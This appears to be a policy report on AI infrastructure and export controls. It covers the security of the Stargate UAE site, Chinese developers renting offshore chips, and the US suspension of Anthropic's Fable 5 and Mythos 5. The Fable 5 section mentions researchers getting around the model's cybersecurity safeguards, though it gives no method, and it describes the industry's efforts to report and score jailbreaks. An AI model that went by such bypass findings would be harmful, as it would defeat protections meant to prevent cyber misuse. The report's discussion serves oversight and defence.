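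The UAE Embassy points to another safeguard, a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. G42 is testing the system to give American partners a live view of how the company uses American chips in the UAE. It is meant to track every workload cryptographically and confirm that only authorised organisations use the chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has called it a welcome step, but also "a voluntary framework".

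Such monitoring could reveal a Chinese company renting chips under its own name. It would be less useful against a front company that passes the identity check, or an authorised customer with a harmful purpose. The embassy does not say whether the system records users' questions and answers or only who ran what. If it records answers, those records would need protection against distillation.

None of these measures directly protects weights from people who control the building. Confidential computing might help, but the published terms do not require it or set a RAND security level for the site.

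### Missiles and dispersed sites

The war that began in February 2026 exposed the site to military attack, a danger the customer checks were never meant to address. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards also declared facilities linked to 18 American technology companies, including Oracle and Microsoft, to be legitimate targets. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain again.

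In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE itself, releasing a video with a map that purportedly showed its location. Two sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war.

The UAE is now revising the campus plan, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single site. Builders would continue with the first phase but add protection. Officials are considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, including military data. Other measures include missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the project's details. Reuters could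 not establish how close the new plan was to completion.

Spreading the chips across several sites makes it harder for one strike to shut down the service, but it may make the weights harder to protect. Each site that runs a model needs its own copy of the weights, or a connection to chips elsewhere that hold them. More copies mean more guards, technicians and machines to trust. A missile can destroy a copy without exposing the weights to the attacker, but it may create a chance to steal them if staff have to evacuate a damaged building or move its equipment in a hurry.

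The war could also make American companies less willing to build in the UAE. Before it began, developers there needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. An analysis in Just Security modelled a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5 percent of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States.

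### The arguments over the deal

Supporters point out that American companies would operate the site. OpenAI could refuse a customer, monitor the use of its models and disconnect the service, none of which it could do if the UAE bought Chinese chips and ran freely available models on them. Capacity is also reserved for approved cloud providers, which supports this argument. But G42 can now receive chips without a licence, and it can use chips outside Stargate UAE, where OpenAI cannot control what runs on them.

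The threat from host-state insiders is harder to address. An Emirati engineer might have legitimate access to the power supply, the network or the machines, and the government could order the engineer to use that access against OpenAI. Supporters can reply that the UAE would risk its supply of American technology if caught, and that it has a record of protecting sensitive technology. The embassy cites the country's civil nuclear programme, which operates under a formal 2009 agreement with the United States. That record is encouraging, but a published nuclear agreement is a stronger commitment than a voluntary chip-monitoring pilot.

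The United States had leverage over the UAE before the chips arrived because it controlled their supply. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. That leverage weakens once the chips are running, because the UAE can keep using them even if relations deteriorate. The United States can still withhold newer chips, and G42's approval expires in April 2027. Epoch AI's projections suggest that most of the leverage remains for now. The first 200 megawatts would provide only about an eighth of the computing power planned for 2028, so the UAE still needs most of its chips.

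The July rule may have used up some of that leverage for little in return. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia, though it reports a promise that American investors would own most of G42. It also notes that the November approvals followed Sheikh Tahnoun's purchase of a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency business founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing does not prove that the purchase influenced the approvals, but while the security terms remain secret, outsiders can't judge whether those terms alone are strong enough to justify the decision.

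The strategic argument for the data centre is that an American refusal would push the UAE towards China. Amos Hochstein, a former US energy envoy, told a Semafor conference in 2025 that America had never managed to restrict technology and should court countries that might otherwise join China's sphere of influence. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, whom the embassy quotes, expects Gulf data centres tied to American companies to outcompete Chinese AI across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. The promise to cut AI ties with China gives the argument some support.

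Critics reply that an Emirati data centre could give Chinese companies American computing power without the chips leaving the UAE. Just Security also mentions reports that G42 has ties to the Chinese company Huawei. Neither side can show what the UAE would have done without the deal. Its ambassador says the country is "not hedging", although MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has recently put more money into a Paris data centre anchored by the French AI company Mistral. That suggests an interest in European alternatives, which is different from turning to China.

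### OpenAI's programme and Washington's

Stargate UAE is the first large project in OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme to build AI infrastructure with foreign partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it at the launch as an effort to work with allies. The Emirati partner supplies the site and much of the money, and also invests in American data centres.

The US government's American AI Exports Program, by contrast, sends money abroad. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes loans and other financing for buyers through the World Bank and American export and development agencies. A national champions initiative would combine partner countries' own AI companies with American technology, and a new branch of the Peace Corps would help governments use AI in public services. The program suits countries that lack advantages such as the UAE's cheap energy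 and large investment funds.

Both programmes can make a partner dependent on American suppliers. The Atlantic Council warns that European and other partners fear a "kill switch" that Washington could use to force a diplomatic agreement. American supporters of the Abu Dhabi deal call this power leverage, but fear of it gives partners a reason to build their own models or look for another supplier, which could reduce the influence the exports were supposed to create.

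The Atlantic Council's summary and the launch statements for Stargate UAE mainly cover construction, finance and adoption. None says who would hold a model's weights or what the developer would have to tell the host about the model's capabilities and failures.

### Effects on disclosure, theft and misuse

The arrangement probably lets American officials learn more about chips in the UAE than they would if G42 bought them elsewhere, but it has had no visible effect on disclosure about the models. OpenAI may also have a financial reason to keep problems private, such as a security failure at an Emirati site, though there is no evidence that it has concealed one. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*, the company signed its November agreements while seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state-backed investors, and had reportedly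 talked to MGX and others about anchoring a $30 billion funding round.

The most important missing fact for judging the project's security risk is where OpenAI will keep its frontier weights. Storing them in Abu Dhabi without strong technical protection would make theft easier, because the UAE controls the territory and one of its senior officials controls the site's owner. The presence of American operators and the threat of losing future chips discourage the UAE from seizing the weights openly, but secret copying would be harder to detect and punish. If OpenAI keeps the weights elsewhere, the remaining danger is mostly distillation through recorded traffic or ordinary use.

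Hosting OpenAI's own service in the UAE need not make misuse much more likely, because the company can keep its filters and suspend accounts. But G42 and Emirati government agencies can also use their chips to run models with weaker safeguards, or open-weight models with none. The July rule gives the armed forces access to such chips without a licence, and the public terms include no separate screening of how the forces use them. Overall, this makes misuse somewhat more likely, though the public accounts of the deal include no confirmed case of Emirati misuse or of a Chinese customer gaining access to these chips.

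## Chinese developers renting compute abroad

Renting American chips to Chinese AI developers is an established business in Singapore, Malaysia and neighbouring countries, while Chinese use of such chips at the new data centre in Abu Dhabi is only a possibility. The developers train models on the rented chips over a network connection. Until November 2026, American export rules clearly restricted who could buy an advanced chip but did not clearly restrict who could rent one. The US government has since extended its controls to large rentals, though some lawyers question its authority to do so.

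### Why developers train abroad

The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line, to Chinese companies. China blocks their import while it builds up its own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. A Chinese developer that rents the chips in Malaysia doesn't buy them or bring them into China.

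The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times report from November 2025, cites two people with direct knowledge who said Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia made only for China. Chinese developers typically leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. One operator in Singapore said the business was "all legally compliant". Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper, and Nvidia declined to comment. The report gives no chip numbers, so it is better evidence that the practice exists than of its scale. Other reports that month described INF Tech, another Chinese company, using a cluster in Indonesia.

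Renting abroad does not suit every task. Chinese technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of China, so they must customise a model there when the work uses a Chinese client's records. They also increasingly use Chinese chips to answer users' questions. According to the same report, DeepSeek trained its models in China on Nvidia chips it had collected before the export bans, and engineers from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei worked at DeepSeek's headquarters.

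If someone stole unfinished Qwen weights from a foreign host's machines, Alibaba would lose only a head start, because it publishes the models' weights anyway. A developer that keeps its weights private would lose more.

### Selling a chip and renting it out

Even before November 2026, a company headquartered in China needed an American licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. Subsidiaries with a Chinese parent company needed one too. In October 2023 BIS barred exports to third countries that were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether this included chips that a foreign owner would rent to a Chinese company.

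According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS's general advice on cloud computing had been that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have closed this gap, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

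The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of the gap itself with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule restricts chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement if they meet reporting conditions, but not from the limits on serving Chinese customers.

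| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys advanced chips, in any country | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Malaysian company buys chips for its own use | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| A data centre outside China rents chips to a Chinese company | Apparently allowed, though BIS now disagrees | Licence needed above a threshold, except for commercial recommender systems |

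The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, each with about the same TPP as an H100. A developer that rented that cluster abroad today would have almost three times the threshold.

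An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between linked sites, because BIS counts them together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule can apply when a data centre changes the use of chips it already has. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide each application on its merits, so the rule does not ban large rentals outright.

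BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. BIS's own lobbying weakens its case. WilmerHale points out that BIS had pushed for a new law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one to regulate such services.

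That law would be the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of restricted American technology over a network, as it already controls exports. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), but the Senate has not passed it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that in early December several lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. If the bill is not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. BIS's rule would remain in force, but a company challenging it in court would have a stronger argument.

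### The accusation against Moonshot

The most prominent allegation about offshore chips concerns Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell line. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*, Kratsios also accused the company of distilling American models and of breaking US export rules and the American developers' terms of service.

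Moonshot is headquartered in China, so buying the servers without a licence would have broken American rules wherever they were. Using another company's servers in Thailand was less clearly illegal in July, since BIS did not announce its stricter reading of the 2023 rule until November. In the quoted statement, Kratsios did not give the number of chips Moonshot used, and said only that it was likely to have trained models on them.

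Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the accusations "completely baseless", Thairath Online reported. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the distillation claim and argued that developers in both countries commonly use distillation. Its reply, in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, does not establish where Moonshot got its chips.

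Kimi K3's strong performance does not settle the matter either, because Moonshot had already made a competitive model with older chips. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) says Moonshot trained that earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on H800s from a stockpile that predated the late-2023 export ban. Kimi K2 Thinking beat leading American models of its time on several standard tests.

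### What developers have reason to hide

A Chinese developer has little to gain from naming the chips it rents. If its technical report mentioned renting Blackwell chips in a particular country, American officials could look for the host and stop further shipments. BIS's claim that large rentals were already illegal makes it risky to disclose them even for models trained years ago.

American officials suspect that developers hide such information. In February 2026 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove technical signs of having used American hardware. The official declined to say how the government knew this, according to the story in the Deccan Herald. The Chinese embassy criticised Washington's "expansive use of export controls". DeepSeek has an incentive to remove such signs, but the accusation isn't evidence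 that it did.

Chinese developers appear to be selective about what they disclose. DeepSeek named its H800s in the V3 technical report, and Moonshot's use of H800s for Kimi K2 Thinking is also public. Both developers reportedly got their chips before the export bans, so disclosing them carried little legal risk. This is what one would expect if legal risk discourages disclosure, though two examples cannot prove it. Developers may also omit hardware details to keep competitors from estimating their costs.

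Some developers are far more open about their models. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights, and Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3's weights eleven days after its launch. Until then, outside developers could not inspect or modify the model independently, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Once they have the weights, they can test what a model can do and how easily its safeguards can be removed. But they can't tell from the weights which chips trained the model or where those chips were.

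Export controls therefore probably discourage disclosure of how Chinese developers train models more than disclosure of what the models can do. Without reliable figures on compute, governments can't easily tell whether a strong Chinese model reflects better methods, stockpiled chips or large foreign rentals, and each would call for a different response.

### Why hosts may not ask

Chinese demand for remote access to compute has helped drive Southeast Asia's data-centre boom, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. An operator that questions its customers closely may lose them to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Export rules can strengthen the incentive not to ask if they punish only companies that know about a violation, because a company can then avoid punishment by not finding out.

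BIS tries to prevent this by requiring chip suppliers to find out about the customers of the data centres they supply. If a data centre will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The supplier is supposed to keep records of the data centre's checks, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control the data centre's customers. A data centre that refuses to check its customers will therefore struggle to buy more chips, though this matters less if it already has all the chips it needs.

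Host governments can make the checks easier or harder. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said it would act against companies that use Singapore to evade them. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that he also offered to facilitate American inspections and said the government tracks how data centres in Singapore use advanced chips. Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply with the American rule. Days earlier, Malaysia had said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. Both governments have a reason to cooperate, since BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

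Inspecting a data center can show whether servers are missing, but it is not enough to find out who uses them, because a server stays in place when a Chinese company rents it over a network. American officials checked Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, in June 2025, and it still came under suspicion of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

### Proposals for customer checks

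The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips, and Nvidia says it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology. Location tracking, like physical inspection, could reveal smuggling but not remote use. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia has also said it will stop selling to companies that rent more than half their chips to Chinese customers. Under this rule, a company with 10,000 H100s could still rent 5,000 of them to Chinese developers, which is far above BIS's threshold.

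The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One sponsor said the bill would give American companies the legal clarity to report. But voluntary reporting would do little about a company that profits from ignoring misuse.

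Privacy objections depend on how much a host must learn about its customers. Checking who owns a customer is less intrusive than monitoring what the customer does, but BIS's exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on how the customer uses the chips. A host that wants to rely on the exemption may need to inspect the customer's work or trust the customer's description of it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need about their customers' customers.

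The restrictions burden many companies that have done nothing wrong. An adviser to AI companies told CNA that he expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and that lenders would wait if an operator couldn't say when its chips would arrive. Telecoms companies and research institutes that want their own chips also need licences in the five countries. They can avoid some of these problems by renting from an American cloud company, which gives American providers an advantage that local competitors may resent.

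Chinese customers could also move from Malaysia to data centres in other countries. The rule applies worldwide, so a licence would still be needed, but the new hosts may be harder to monitor. NDTV Profit mentions reports that Moonshot sought access to chips through European data centres, and Chinese companies were already expanding their use of Middle Eastern ones in 2025. Customers could also switch to Chinese chips, which would leave American officials with less information and no power to cut them off. But most Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips for training in 2025, so a forced switch would probably slow them down, at least at first.

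It is less clear that the checks would prevent misuse. US officials worry about Chinese military and intelligence users, but BIS's threshold depends on where a company is headquartered and the amount of compute, not on whether its model is dangerous. Under this rule, a Chinese company would need a licence for harmless large-scale medical research, but a criminal group based elsewhere would not need one.

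## American control of foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Unlike the rules on rented chips, which restrict who can make advanced models, this requirement restricted who could use finished ones. An earlier American control, from January 2025, covered only copies of model weights, and the government never enforced it.

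### The 2025 control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. The rule limited chip exports and created a category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer does not publish. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse one unless the destination was on a list of favoured countries, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains.

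The category applied to models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations, or steps of arithmetic. At peak speed, one Nvidia H100 chip would need about 1,600 years to do that much work, and 10,000 would need about two months. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed. BIS counted later fine-tuning towards the total. It did not believe that any model had yet reached the threshold, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

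The rule exempted published weights and any closed model that took less computing to train than the largest published one, so the effective threshold would have risen whenever someone published a bigger model. A company could also build a closed model on published weights without a licence, as long as its additional training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher. The rule also applied to foreign developers. A German company that trained a large closed model in Germany on chips subject to American export rules could need an American licence to send the weights to France.

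Companies had 120 days to comply. Just before the deadline in May 2025, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The new rule on renting chips finally removed category 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, but it had no practical force. Its removal matters more for weights hosted abroad than for ordinary users. If OpenAI places a copy of a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, no American export category specifically covers the weights.

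### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was meant for selected members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that helps organisations find flaws in important software before attackers do.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived on the evening of 12 June. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. The department reportedly sent the letter because Amazon researchers had found that they could get around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

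The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both Anthropic's account and that of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor, and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. In later tests, it found that several less capable models could produce the same results.

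| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Open to the public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Open to users worldwide | US organisations first, with foreign partners' access still under discussion |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first relaxed the controls in a letter of 26 June, which allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), also covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained an additional filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also interrupts more harmless programming work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), testers at the Commerce Department's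 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, his letter named three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and to report malicious activity. The commitment on releases also applies to future models. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes a post on X in which Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

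### A licence requirement by letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter was on the scale of the one to Anthropic, which covered nearly everyone outside the United States, for products that had needed no licence the day before.

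Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Its restrictions looked broader than the legal basis it cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the main regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter applied equally to a Canadian hospital and a Russian intelligence agency, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

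### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, the model's answers and access itself.

Export law applies most clearly to model weights, but users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect employees who were neither American citizens nor permanent residents. It might deny access to a few potential thieves, but it could also lock out researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

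Some of the models' answers might count as exports, because American rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Such information could include help with controlled hacking tools. But the June letter named the models rather than particular kinds of answer, and it did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

Commerce's case was weakest on access. The deemed-export rule applies only when a company releases technology to a foreign national. BIS said in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, so being able to access it is not enough. People who use Fable 5 see its replies, but not its weights, architecture or source code. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing supported the same reading.

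Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a slow release. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers distill its models. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An expert can reconstruct source code from object code with much effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code.

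The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a model's abilities than reverse engineering is to recover a program, especially if the White House is right about Moonshot. But the danger comes from customers who send questions in bulk. That is a good reason to limit and investigate those accounts, but not to cut off ordinary users, such as a Japanese office worker who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

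Anthropic might also have cited the exemption for widely distributed software in its defence. The Treasury's sanctions powers would not have been a clear alternative for the government. They already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

Rozenshtein calls the legal authority for the order plausible, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. Harvard Law Review's judgment deserves more weight because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the case is less likely to produce a ruling on whether that authority exists.

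BIS's November 2026 rule extends its authority over remote services, but only through the chips used to provide them. According to Holland & Knight, computing power that a data centre supplies to a non-Chinese customer also counts towards the limit on serving Chinese companies if that customer provides advanced models to a Chinese company. A European developer that sells its model in China could therefore create a licensing problem for the data centre it rents. The rule does not settle whether a foreigner who sends a question to a model in the United States receives an export. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

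### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The government restricted OpenAI's next model without using export law. In late June, the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

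OpenAI complied. It had shown the government the model for about a month and expected that it might have to release the model in stages. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners. These limits applied to both American and foreign customers. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

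The White House describes the arrangement as voluntary. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a framework in which companies could give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026). When the limits on GPT-5.6 ended in early July, an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", because the same order bars mandatory licensing of releases.

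That is hard to reconcile with the commerce secretary's statement that he approved Fable 5. OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were offline, so it had seen what could happen to a company that resisted. Fortune (2026) calls the result "essentially a licensing regime". This is accurate in practice, although the licence has no published criteria and a company cannot apply for it in the usual way.

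### What the US government learned

The strongest argument for the order is that it got the government more information. Anthropic promised designated officials expanded early access to models that advance national-security capabilities and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff would work with government testers, and the company would set aside computing power for the testers' research. Anthropic would also report significant jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) and share the fixes for officials to test independently. The government would see the company's threat intelligence reports before publication.

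It is uncertain how much of this the order produced. Anthropic had worked with the US government on testing for nearly two years, and American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The company says its list combines existing work with new proposals. Faster reports of jailbreaks look like a real gain, since testers who quickly learn of a bypass can check whether other models have the same weakness.

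The information also goes mainly to Washington. Nothing in the three commitments requires Anthropic to tell a foreign government about malicious activity, even if the victims are in that country. The Commerce Department itself disclosed little. It didn't publish the evidence behind the order, and Just Security argued that the department should explain the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models might face the same treatment.

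Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law might produce the same reports without the shutdown, because companies would know in advance what they had to report and what the consequences might be.

### The cost of reporting a weakness

The episode could discourage companies from looking for weaknesses and reporting them. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and offers its models to cloud customers. After Amazon's researchers reported a weakness, everyone lost access to the product for more than two weeks, including Amazon's own customers. A company in Amazon's position might next time tell only the developer, or ask its researchers to write less down. Developers might invite fewer outsiders to look for faults. Anthropic warned that applying the same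 standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can block every jailbreak.

If Sacks is right, however, that Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online by fixing the weakness promptly, then the order punished a refusal to act rather than the report, and companies have less to fear. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what officials asked for before 12 June.

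A company that suspects political motives and expects hostile treatment has an even stronger reason to keep bad news to itself. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the later request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

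After the order, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks and created a team to monitor reports around the clock. These steps don't suggest that the company became more secretive. They are only modest evidence against the fear of greater secrecy, though, because Anthropic was trying to regain the government's trust, and a partner that quietly decides not to report something leaves no public trace.

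With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same work. With a shared scale, someone who finds a minor flaw could be more confident that reporting it will not take a product offline. But the companies writing the scale benefit from low scores, and that confidence would be justified only if the Commerce Department agrees to follow the scale.

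The order was a crude way to prevent misuse. It shut out criminals and foreign spies, but also the people who defend hospitals and power companies, while other models with the relevant abilities stayed online. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 and blocked an allied government's security team. The improved filter targets the behaviour that worried officials, wherever the user comes from, and Anthropic could have added it without a nationality rule.

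### Allies and Project Glasswing

Foreign organisations had only just begun to gain access to Anthropic's most capable models when the order came. Project Glasswing started in April 2026 with about 50 partners, which used an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview. Kerry (2026) recalls in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the project's initial restriction to American participants frustrated foreign diplomats. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, bringing the total to around 200.

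The new members worked in fields such as power, healthcare and communications, and came from more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing an unnamed source, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among those countries. Members had to meet security requirements before receiving access, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). The order ten days later made no exception for members that had met those requirements. It did not cover Mythos Preview, so partners that already had the older model could presumably keep it.

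Allied leaders raised the problem at the G7 summit in France in mid-June. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes a compromise in which Washington would grant access to "trusted partners". Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the same phrase, but the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 that day were American. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing foreign members' access with the US government. British government testers, who had helped examine Fable 5 before its release, later had no access to Mythos 5.1.

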